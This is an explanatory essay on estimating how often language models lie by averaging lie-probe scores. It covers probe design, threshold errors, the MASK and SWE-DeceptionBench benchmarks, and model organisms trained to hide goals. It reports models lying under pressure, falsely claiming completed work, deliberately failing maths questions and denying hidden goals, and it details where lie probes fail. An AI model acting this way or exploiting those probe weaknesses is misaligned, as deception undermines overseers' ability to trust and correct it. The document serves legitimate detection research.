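# Averaging lie-probe scores to estimate how prone a language model is to deceive

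## Lie probes and the step from one response to a whole model

A lie probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal state, recorded while the model writes, to score the response for signs of lying. Researchers built these probes to catch individual lies, but they can also average a model's scores over many prompts to estimate its deceptive propensity, or roughly how often it lies across a stated set of situations. The validity of this estimate depends on several assumptions, and a better probe would satisfy only some of them.

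*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie narrowly, as a statement the model asserts while believing it to be false. It takes the model's belief to be whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This definition excludes hallucination, where a model gets something wrong without believing otherwise. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood" for much the same thing. Under that definition, a model that holds a mistaken belief and asserts the opposite has told a knowing falsehood, even though its statement happens to be true. The term doesn't cover a response that misleads through true statements the model believes. So even a perfect lie probe would cover only part of what people ordinarily mean by deception.

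### Activations and linear probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer after layer to choose the next token. Probes usually read the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The activations at a token depend on everything earlier in the conversation as well as the token itself, so the same sentence can produce different activations after different instructions.

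A linear probe takes the activations at one layer and one token, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. If h_t stands for the activations at token t, the token's score is

s_t = w · h_t + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The usual training method, logistic regression, converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s_t)), and adjusts w and b until that probability comes out high on examples labelled deceptive and low on examples labelled honest.

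The running example from here on is the probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained it on pairs of examples, one with an instruction to be honest and the other with an instruction to be deceptive. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) followed the same approach with 306 pairs and printed one of them. One example in that pair opens with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the other with an instruction to pretend to be an honest one. Both contain the same response, "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France."

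This is an odd way to teach a classifier about lying, because neither half contains a lie. The researchers write the response themselves, it is true both times, and the label "deceptive" describes only the instruction. They also drop the last five tokens of each response. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that after "The blue whale is the", the sentence could still continue with "largest" or "smallest", so the probe cannot simply pick up whether the stated fact is true. At that point, the two halves differ in the state that the instruction has put the model in. The hope is that this state amounts to an intention to mislead, but it could be something simpler, such as a trace of the word "dishonest" in the prompt.

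The wording of the instructions strongly affects how well a probe works. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of settings, and found that the choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of tokens 0.6%. For *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) built their own version of the Apollo probe for two Chinese models, and tried ten wordings before settling on one.

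### From token scores to one score per response

A trained probe gives a score at every token of a new response. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) shows this as coloured text, with red for tokens that look deceptive to the probe and blue for tokens that look honest. To get a single number for the response, researchers usually take the mean:

S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T

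for a response of T tokens. This is the per-response score, and it is already an average before anybody averages over prompts.

Averaging token scores can hide a lie that takes up only a few tokens. Suppose a response has ten tokens, and the two that contain the lie score +3 while the other eight score −1. The mean is −0.2, so the response looks mildly honest. Apollo Research's short summary of its work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), lists this as a common failure of the probe, in which the token scores look reasonable but the mean is wrong. Researchers also differ over which tokens to average, so two groups can get different scores from the same response and the same weights. Panfilov and colleagues include the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, while Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, leave it out of their version of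 the Apollo probe.

### Measuring how well a probe detects lies

Suppose a probe has scored ten responses, and the researchers know which of them are lies.

| Responses | Per-response scores |
|---|---|
| Five lies | 9, 8, 6, 5, 2 |
| Five honest responses | 7, 4, 3, 1, 0 |

Researchers have to pick a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. With a threshold of 4.5, the probe flags four of the five lies, a true-positive rate of 80%, and one of the five honest responses, a false-positive rate of 20%. Subtracting the false-positive rate from the true-positive rate gives Youden's J, which is 0.6 here. J is 0 for a detector that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect detector. If the researchers cannot tolerate false alarms and raise the threshold to 7.5, the false-positive rate drops to zero, but the probe catches only two of the five lies and J falls to 0.4.

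AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest response. There are 25 ways to pair a lie with an honest response in the table, and the lie scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing would give 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest responses above lies.

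A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect few lies at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts containing falsification. At 1% it caught 18.9%, so halving the false alarms also removed two thirds of the detections. Al Zami and colleagues tested a probe on lies in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it demonstrably can answer. The probe, at the model's middle layer, separates these lies well from honest answers of the same kind, but at a threshold that flags 1% of responses to ordinary instructions, it catches none of the 139 lies. The results differ because the honest responses used for comparison differ. The lies tend to score higher than honest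 answers to similar questions, but at least 1% of ordinary responses score higher than all or nearly all of the lies.

### The Apollo results and a threshold error

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings very different from statements about the Eiffel Tower. These included a chatbot playing a dishonest car salesman, a trading bot that secretly uses insider tips, and a model that pretends in an exam to have forgotten dangerous knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. The researchers still judged this too weak for a robust defence.

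Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, later found an error in how the released code set the detection threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold should be set so that only 1% of ordinary responses have a mean score above it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the ordinary responses and took the 99th percentile of the token scores, so it compared the mean score of a response with a threshold meant for single tokens. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the published performance only by repeating this error. When they corrected it, the detection rate on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

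The probe had not changed, so the corrected threshold must be higher than the old one, which must have had a false-alarm rate above 1%. The 73.2% figure applies only to the role-playing test. The correction does not affect the AUROC figures, because they don't depend on a threshold.

Even with the code corrected, "1% false positives" could mislead, because the 1% is the rate on ordinary chat. Apollo Research observed that the probe gives much lower scores to ordinary chat than to its test scenarios, and concluded that the probe may partly detect text *about* deception. Honest answers in a conversation about insider trading could therefore set off the probe far more than 1% of the time.

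Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo method does little better than chance on models trained to lie about hidden behaviours. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since reported strong results in that setting, using larger, non-linear probes trained on 163,016 transcripts. In one test, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. The best probe caught 94% of the lies with 3% false positives.

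### Catching a lie and estimating a rate

All of these figures describe how well a probe classifies single responses, which is what a monitor needs to stop a lie in progress. They don't measure how often a model lies, and a model can lie in some responses and not in others even on one topic. Casademunt and colleagues found that the Qwen3 models usually state falsehoods when asked about the Uyghurs but occasionally answer truthfully. Even if a probe classified every one of those answers correctly, estimating how often the models lie would still require choosing a set of questions and calculating the share of answers that are lies.

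Statisticians call the second task quantification. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021), which describes a competition on the problem, notes that the obvious method, classifying every item and counting, usually gives suboptimal estimates, which get worse the further the new data drift from the training data. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) reports that counting also works badly for medical data, where the estimate can be too high or too low.

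In the corrected Apollo figures, a probe catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of honest responses. If a model lies in 10 of 1,000 responses, the probe would flag about 7 lies and 10 honest responses, which suggests a lying rate of 1.7% when the true rate is 1%. If a model lies in 500 of 1,000 responses, the probe would flag 366 lies and 5 honest responses, which suggests a rate of 37.1% when the true rate is 50%. The probe therefore overestimates the lying rate of the more honest model and underestimates that of the less honest one. A probe too weak to establish that any single response is a lie may still support a decent estimate of the lying rate, if its error rates are stable and known.

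Averaging the raw scores requires no threshold, so it avoids the kind of mistake that Cooney and colleagues found. But the average has no natural unit. An average of 0.4 does not mean that the model lies 40% of the time, and the probe's training provides no way to convert the average into a lying rate.

To measure propensity, Panfilov and colleagues gave more than 80 models harmful requests, along with an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking a harmful answer, and counted how often each model chose to fake. They used probes separately, to check whether individual responses from open models were deceptive. Averaging probe scores would be most attractive where such counting is impossible because no one can tell from the text whether a response is a lie. Auditors have already used probe scores to compare models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues,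 2025), a team deciding which of five models were hiding their abilities used these comparisons as part of its evidence.

### The argument in six premises

The case for reading an averaged score as a measure of the model runs as follows.

1. Deceptive propensity is well defined. Once somebody fixes a set of situations and how much each one counts, there is a definite rate at which the model lies in them.
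2. The per-response scores track lying, and do not merely track something that accompanied deception in the probe's training examples.
3. The mean of the scores recovers the rate of lying, or at least rises and falls with it.
4. The means are comparable between models, so that a higher average indicates more lying even though each model has its own activations and often its own probe.
5. The tested contexts represent the contexts that matter, in particular those the model will meet in use.
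6. The average does not omit the dangerous cases, such as lies that the model tells only under rare conditions.

If all six premises hold, the averaged score measures how prone a model is to deceive in the situations people care about. Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. A developer who wants to know whether retraining has made a model lie more on one fixed set of prompts doesn't need the fifth and sixth, but still needs the fourth, because retraining changes the activations that the probe reads. Declaring a model safe to release because its average score is low requires all six.

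## Deceptive propensity as a rate over stated contexts

The first premise was that a model has a definite rate of lying once somebody fixes a set of situations and how much each one counts. Write M for the model and D for the context distribution, which is that set of situations with their weights. The deceptive propensity of M over D is

π(M, D) = Σ_c D(c) · P(M lies | c)

where the sum runs over the contexts c, D(c) is the weight of a context, and the weights add up to 1. P(M lies | c) is the probability that a response sampled from the model in that context is a lie. In words, π is the expected share of lies when somebody draws contexts from D and samples one response in each.

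Suppose a model lies in 2% of its responses to ordinary requests and in 40% of its responses to users who press it to say something false. If 5% of conversations involve such pressure, π is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 40% = 3.9%. If half do, π is 21%. The model is the same in both cases, so "this model lies 21% of the time" means little without the contexts and weights used to calculate the figure.

### How MASK turns lying into a rate

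In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) computed a rate of this kind from 1,500 examples. Each example centres on a proposition that a model might lie about, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. To learn what the model believes, the researchers usually ask about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the proposition.

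They also put the model under pressure, with a system prompt and a request that make a false statement useful, for instance in a grant proposal or a press statement. A second language model identifies which version of the proposition each answer asserts, and a program compares that version with the tested model's belief and counts a mismatch as a lie. The researchers class answers that avoid the proposition as evasions. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies. Evasions and missing beliefs don't count as lies, so a model that evaded every question would get a perfect score.

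Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Every model gave explicitly honest answers in fewer than half of the examples. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, they disagreed with the automated pipeline on roughly one in seven. That much disagreement makes the label on a single response unreliable, but it is tolerable when comparing rates as far apart as 27% and 63%.

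### Weights and sampling settings

MASK gives every example the same weight, so D depends on the make-up of the dataset. In Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, 27% supply the relevant facts in the system prompt and 8.4% test whether the model will invent or manipulate statistics. There is no reason to expect real-world pressured conversations to occur in those proportions. The mix may have little effect on D here, since Ren and colleagues found that no type of example accounted for a disproportionate share of the lies.

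P(M lies | c) also depends on how the model is run. Anyone reporting a rate should state the temperature (which controls how random the sampling is), the amount of reasoning allowed, and whether the system prompt counts as part of the model or part of the context. Ren and colleagues improved the honesty of Llama 2 7B by 12.2% by adding an instruction to be honest.

A single sample per prompt is enough to estimate π, but it can't distinguish a model that lies occasionally on every prompt from one that always lies on certain prompts. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted an example as a lie if any of the ten responses was one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. If the model had a 26.6% chance of lying on every example, ten independent runs would have produced at least one lie on 1 − 0.734^10, or about 95%, of them. But on more than half of the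 examples, it didn't lie in any of the ten runs. Its lies must be concentrated in a minority of prompts, so the 26.6% depends heavily on how many such prompts the dataset contains.

### The denominator

The formula divides lies by all responses. One could instead divide by the responses in which a lie was possible:

π′(M, D) = P(M lies) / P(a lie was possible)

The two can differ greatly. In the MASK figures below, the last column is the number of lies divided by the number of answers that were either lies or explicitly honest.

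| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasion or no belief | Lies among all examples | Lies among committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 48.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 26.6% | 35.8% |

The small Llama model lies about half as often as Claude by the first denominator but more often by the second, because it seldom commits to an answer that can be classed as honest or as a lie.

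The last column isn't quite π′. The denominator of π′ should include evasions when the model holds a belief, since it could have lied, but exclude examples where the model has no belief to lie about. MASK's figures combine the two groups, so Llama's π′ lies somewhere between 13.1% and 48.5%.

Small models lack beliefs about more topics, so removing the examples where a model has no belief means scoring each model on a different set of contexts instead of the same D. Keeping those examples makes ignorance look like honesty. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of about −0.6. The correlation weakened when they removed the examples without a belief, so part of it came from counting those examples in the denominator. Reporting both rates, along with the share of examples removed, seems safest.

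Other measurements of propensity have the same problem. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the choices they make in concrete dilemmas. Letting the models answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, then discarding those answers, raised the rank correlation between the two from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large Llama model. Allowing such answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models.

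An averaged lie-probe score also depends on this choice, though usually nobody makes it deliberately. The probe scores every response, including evasions and answers to questions on which the model has no belief. For a model like Llama 3.2 1B, nearly three quarters of the responses in the average could be neither lies nor honest answers.

### Pressure to lie

MASK measures lying under pressure. According to Scale Labs, contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against seven named models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and about 65% of the prompts survived filtering. The resulting rate is useful for comparing models under pressure, though the selection may be unfair to those seven. Because people selected the prompts for their ability to produce lies, the rate doesn't predict how often a pressured user will get a lie.

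Isolating the effect of pressure requires holding the task fixed. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models software engineering requests that were impossible to satisfy, such as proving from a limited set of tests that a system has no defects. They counted a response as deceptive if the model recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable. If the model didn't notice the problem, they counted the response as a capability failure instead. The deception rate was 49.88% with neutral wording, 55.60% when the user offered a reward and 68.45% when the user threatened bad consequences.

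Pressure added almost 19 percentage points, but the neutral rate was already close to half. "Neutral" means only that the user added no reward or threat. Every request still contained an impossible demand, and admitting it was impossible would disappoint the user.

A model can also have a motive to deceive when no user pressures it. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone et al., 2026) puts four AI agents in a game with four rooms, three containing food and one a "death room" that costs points. Food is worth more to an agent that doesn't share it. One agent knows which room is the death room, and nobody instructs it to deceive the others. Across eight models playing that role, the rate of deceptive behaviour ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew the location, deception fell sharply in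 six of the eight models.

Casey and colleagues also count keeping silent, so these figures are not values of π for lying. In 69% of its runs, Grok 4.6 said nothing or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room. The researchers also ran every model at its provider's default sampling settings, which the service they used does not disclose. With 49 runs per model, the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Terra is 2% to 17%.

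### Benign prompts with no inducement

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, tried to remove the motive entirely. They gave 16 models logic puzzles called Contact Searching Questions. Each puzzle lists, in shuffled order, who can contact whom, and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. The answer is yes in a linked puzzle, where the chain is complete, and no in a broken puzzle, where one link is missing. After a broken puzzle, they asked in the same conversation about a shorter stretch of the chain that contains the same gap. They took the answer to the short question as the model's belief and the answer to the long one as its statement.

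From the answers they compute two scores. The deceptive behaviour score starts from the probability that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. The deceptive intention score starts from

log [ P(correct | linked) / P(correct | broken) ]

which is positive if the model tends to fill in missing links and negative if it tends to overlook links that exist. The researchers repeat both measurements with the question reversed ("cannot contact") and combine the two versions through a geometric mean, which cancels any general fondness for the word "yes" or "no".

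In puzzles with ten people, the behaviour score was 0.617 for GPT-4.1 mini, 0.280 for GPT-4o and zero for o3-mini and o4-mini. For most models, both scores grew as the chains got longer. Models with a high behaviour score also tended to have an intention score far from zero in either direction (rank correlation above 0.69). Changing the temperature made little difference. Wu and colleagues interpret the two scores rising together as deception that the models initiate themselves.

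The behaviour score, however, is the geometric mean of the rates on direct and reversed questions, not a share of responses. On reversed questions, o3-mini gave the inconsistent pair of answers 10.4% of the time, but it never did so on direct questions, so its score is 0.

The overall scores also depend on how chain lengths are weighted. Wu and colleagues average over chains of 2 to 80 people, weighting each length n in proportion to 1/n. Lengths up to 10 therefore get ln(10/2) / ln(80/2), or 44%, of the weight, but make up only about a tenth of the range. Most models do worse on long chains, so equal weights would make their overall scores worse.

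A more basic doubt is whether the models are lying at all. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the intention score can't separate a lie from a systematic hallucination, and that the behaviour score can't separate a lie from a lack of ability, so they rely on the two scores together. But a model could score high on both without ever asserting anything it believed to be false at the time. Suppose it loses track of long chains and then assumes that they are complete. It gets the long broken puzzles wrong and the short ones right, so its behaviour score is high. It also does well on linked puzzles and badly on broken ones, so its intention score is high.

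One of their own experiments fits this explanation. They added a message in which the user expresses a strong intuition that a path exists. The intention scores of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B moved towards filling in links, as expected if the models tend to agree with the user, but the behaviour scores barely changed. The length of the chain had a much larger effect. These results are hard to use as a rate of lying on benign prompts, but they show how difficult it is to establish what a model believes without a separate neutral question.

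### Ordinary use

For someone deciding whether to deploy a model, the most relevant D is usually the mix of requests the model will receive. This D is also the hardest to work with, because the researcher needs a representative sample of real conversations and has to establish what the model believed in each one, without the prepared belief questions that MASK has for most of its examples.

The nearest evidence comes from work by Smyth and colleagues (2026), as described by Casey and colleagues, in which agents had to review a set of files in a realistic task. In most runs the agents skipped some of the files, and in most of those runs they falsely claimed a complete review or concealed the gap. This happened in over a quarter of all runs, which is worrying for routine office work with no apparent inducement to deceive. But the figure covers only one task, and some of the concealment may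 not have involved a false statement.

### Propensity as a latent trait

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, object to measuring a propensity as a rate. They argue that such rates depend on the mix of situations in a benchmark and often fail to distinguish a tendency from a lack of ability or a habit of refusing. They instead treat a propensity as a latent trait, an unobserved number θ that belongs to the model and helps explain its behaviour across tasks.

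Their starting point is item response theory, the mathematics behind many standardised tests. For an ability, the usual model makes the chance of success on a task σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), b is the difficulty of the task and a controls how steeply the curve rises. More ability always helps. With a propensity, both too much and too little can hurt, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves:

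P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

The limits b_l and b_u are the ends of an "ideal band". The constant A raises the chance of success to 1 in the middle of the band. A further adjustment steepens the curves for narrow bands to keep the chance close to one half at either end.

One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too risk-averse takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. The researchers use many tasks with known bands to look for the θ that makes the model's pattern of successes and failures most likely. GPT-4.1 assigns the bands using a written rubric.

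The study tested four propensities, none of which was deception: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one doesn't know about. When system prompts were used to push models along each scale, the estimated θ followed with a correlation of 0.9 or more in most cases. Failures included a correlation of 0.12 for one model on introversion.

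They then tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. On six existing benchmarks, they trained a classifier on five and tested it on the sixth. Adding propensities to a list of required abilities raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of 12 models (p = 0.0068). When the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. A real trait should improve predictions on unfamiliar tasks, but this improvement is small. The classifier's inputs were also annotations of the questions, so the result is more direct evidence that those annotations carry information than that one θ per model holds everywhere.

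Nothing in the mathematics excludes deception. Suppose θ stood for a tendency to deceive, and "success" meant an honest answer. Too little deceptiveness would never be a problem, so the lower limit would drop out, and the chance of a lie in context c would be σ(a(θ − b_c)), where b_c is the level of θ at which the model lies half the time. The rate would then follow from the trait:

π(M, D) = Σ_c D(c) · σ(a(θ − b_c))

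Given such a θ, one could calculate the model's lying rate in any context whose b_c was known, even if nobody had tested the model there. That would be a much more powerful result than a benchmark score. It would also be a risky claim, because it implies that a model with a higher θ lies more in every context, and any reversal of ranking between contexts would count against it.

Nobody has yet published the inputs this calculation needs. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, but none of them is deception or honesty, and the closest is Machiavellianism. The paper provides rubrics and test questions but does not estimate θ for any model. The bands are also uncertain. An automated rater reproduced both intended limits exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level on both for 83.2%.

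For now, the rate is the more defensible definition. It supports statements such as "this model lied in 27% of these examples, at these settings", and fair comparisons between models on the same examples. If researchers publish the rate for each type of context, others can recompute π with different weights, but they can't extend it to types of context that nobody tested. An averaged probe score over a fixed set of prompts is, at best, an estimate of such a rate. Anyone who uses that score to predict a model's behaviour elsewhere is assuming a latent trait of deceptiveness that these studies have not measured.

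## Whether the scores track lying

The second premise was that the per-response scores track lying. Scoring more prompts can't make it true, because averaging removes only one of the two kinds of error that a probe makes. Write the score of response i as

S_i = m + d·L_i + r_i + e_i

Here L_i is 1 if the response is a lie and 0 if it isn't, m is the score of a typical honest response, and d is how much a lie adds to the score. The random error, e_i, has a mean of zero and varies without pattern across responses. The recurring error, r_i, appears whenever the context has some feature that the probe responds to, such as an instruction to play a character.

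Averaging scores over many responses removes most of the random error, but not errors that recur whenever the model writes a certain kind of response. If the random errors have a standard deviation of σ, their mean over n responses has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Suppose σ is 2, a lie adds 3 points to the score, and writing in character adds 1 point, whether or not what the model writes is true. Over 10,000 responses, the standard deviation of the mean random error is about 0.02. But if 30% of the prompts ask for a character, the recurring error adds 0.3 to the average, as much as if the model had lied 10 percentage points more often.

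A mediocre probe that errs at random can therefore be more useful for averaging than a better one whose mistakes cluster in particular contexts. Both kinds of mistake can lower the AUROC, so a single AUROC isn't enough to tell which kind a probe makes. That requires tests that vary only whether the model lies, or that hold this fixed and vary everything else.

### Verifying that a model is lying

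Such tests need responses that researchers know are lies, so the researchers must know what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the sentence as a reflex, with no internal sense of saying anything false. The output is the same in all three cases, but a lie probe should respond only in the first.

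This is a practical problem for research on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to show a known behaviour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of them and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For instance, one model was meant to believe that its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender, but on unfamiliar tasks it treated the user as a man 23% of the time.

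Errors in a test's answer key can also make labels wrong. One existing test counts models as lying if they answer hazardous science questions correctly under neutral wording and incorrectly under a harmful framing. If the key is wrong, a correct answer under the harmful framing can be labelled a lie. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, it disagreed with the key on 34% of the responses labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest.

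The researchers therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The 13 models have seven hidden behaviours between them, including fabricating citations, deliberately failing maths questions asked in English, and assuming the user's gender. Each model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief.

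One of these models, translating a user's sentence about a trip to a bakery into French, reasons that the user is female and picks the feminine verb forms. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, the model reasons that it does but should deny it, and then says it doesn't. To check that the models held such beliefs outside the training examples, the researchers used new tasks where the belief mattered only indirectly. The gender models acted on their trained belief in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

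This verification is partly circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method can detect. It excludes lies that leave no trace in the written reasoning, which may be harder to detect. It also favours any detector that reads the reasoning. The detection rate for verified lies could therefore be higher than the rate for lies in general.

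### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors. The first is the Apollo probe. The second is the Did-You-Lie probe, which reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. For the third, the Unrelated Questions classifier, the model is asked 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation. The classifier looks for a pattern in the log-probabilities ("logprobs") that the model assigns to "yes" and "no", and uses no activations. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which is given the conversation and the model's reasoning but not the system prompt.

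The first test covered 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. System prompts then told the model to be honest or gave it a reason to lie, with 64 prompts of each kind and about 5,000 responses in all. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

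On the trained model organisms, the three detectors other than the judge did much worse. The table gives medians, and the figures for prompted lies come from the same base models. Balanced accuracy averages the true-positive rate and the share of honest responses that the detector correctly passes. It equals (1 + J)/2, where J is Youden's J, so 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
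|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because of the filter.

For the Apollo probe, the drop in balanced accuracy means that J fell from 0.70 to 0.04, so its verdicts were barely better than chance. The AUROC fell less, so lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but the threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary chat, was in the wrong place. The AUROC is the fairer guide for averaging raw scores, but at 0.75, an honest response still outscores a lie in one pair out of four.

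The researchers also gave the gender instructions as a system prompt to a Qwen 3.5 27B with no special training. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was still at chance (0.50), with an AUROC of 0.68, so it seems to handle this kind of lie badly whether the lie comes from training or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85, so its trouble with the trained models probably comes from the training. Both failures would recur from prompt to prompt, so a larger sample wouldn't fix them.

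### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, got much better results on seven of the same hidden behaviours. Their training data, called FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), consists mostly of conversations in which the text itself shows whether the last statement is false. About three quarters of the examples take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" These examples cover all four combinations of honest and deceptive first answers and follow-up replies, so a probe can't succeed by detecting an earlier lie or by learning that "yes" is usually the lie. The researchers also balanced the number of lies and honest statements and controlled for length. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

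As another precaution when scoring, the researchers often add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the conversation once with the prewritten answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and take the difference. This removes the part of r_i that doesn't depend on the answer, including the effect of any feature of the context that raises both scores equally.

The most informative test compares two models that give the same denial when only one is lying. Both are built on Qwen 3.6 27B, and the lying model's hidden goal is to steer certain users towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud company. The researchers removed the written reasoning, leaving transcripts with the same structure, so the text could not show which denial was the lie. The largest probe, a small neural network that reads six layers and every token of the last exchange, separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of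 0.995. This is good evidence that a probe's score can depend on what the model believes and not just on the text.

Two separately trained models could still differ in ways unrelated to belief, so a further test used the Bird Labs model alone, which has the goal only when the system prompt marks the user as a business customer. For business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials at a false-positive rate of 2%. For free users, with the same weights and one changed line in the prompt, it flagged only 2% of the denials. But denials to free users still tended to score higher than denials of other goals, with an AUROC of about 0.75. This difference has little effect at a strict threshold, but in an average of raw scores it would look like some additional lying.

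The Bird Labs model was also the easiest of the eight that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested. The table's last column shows the AUROC when the conversation already contains an example of the hidden behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour that the model denies | AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false positives | AUROC after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs to business customers | 1.00 | 94% | 1.00 |
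| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.98 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.99 |
| Fabricates citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.99 |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 17% | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 0.88 |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 0.93 |
| Fails maths questions in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.93 |

Two models could lie equally often and get different averages because they lie about different things.

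Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the probe isn't at fault for the maths result, and that the model may not believe it has the goal until it has just acted on it. The jump from 0.63 to 0.93 supports this explanation. But they had kept only lies whose reasoning mentioned the goal. Their activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, also reached 0.80 on the same lies, so the activations held some information that the probe missed. Without independent evidence about what the model believed, any miss could be excused by saying that the model held no belief.

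### Why the two studies disagree

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their largest probe with Did-You-Lie on the seven hidden behaviours that both studies used. Their probe's median AUROC was 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. To see how much of the gap came from the larger probe, they trained simple linear probes on FIBS, each reading a single layer. Among the four deeper layers, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. The probe's design therefore explains about half of the gap if the comparison uses the best of these layers, and all of it if it uses the worst. The rest could come from the training data, the form of the question, the base models or the choice of honest answers for comparison, which the study doesn't separate.

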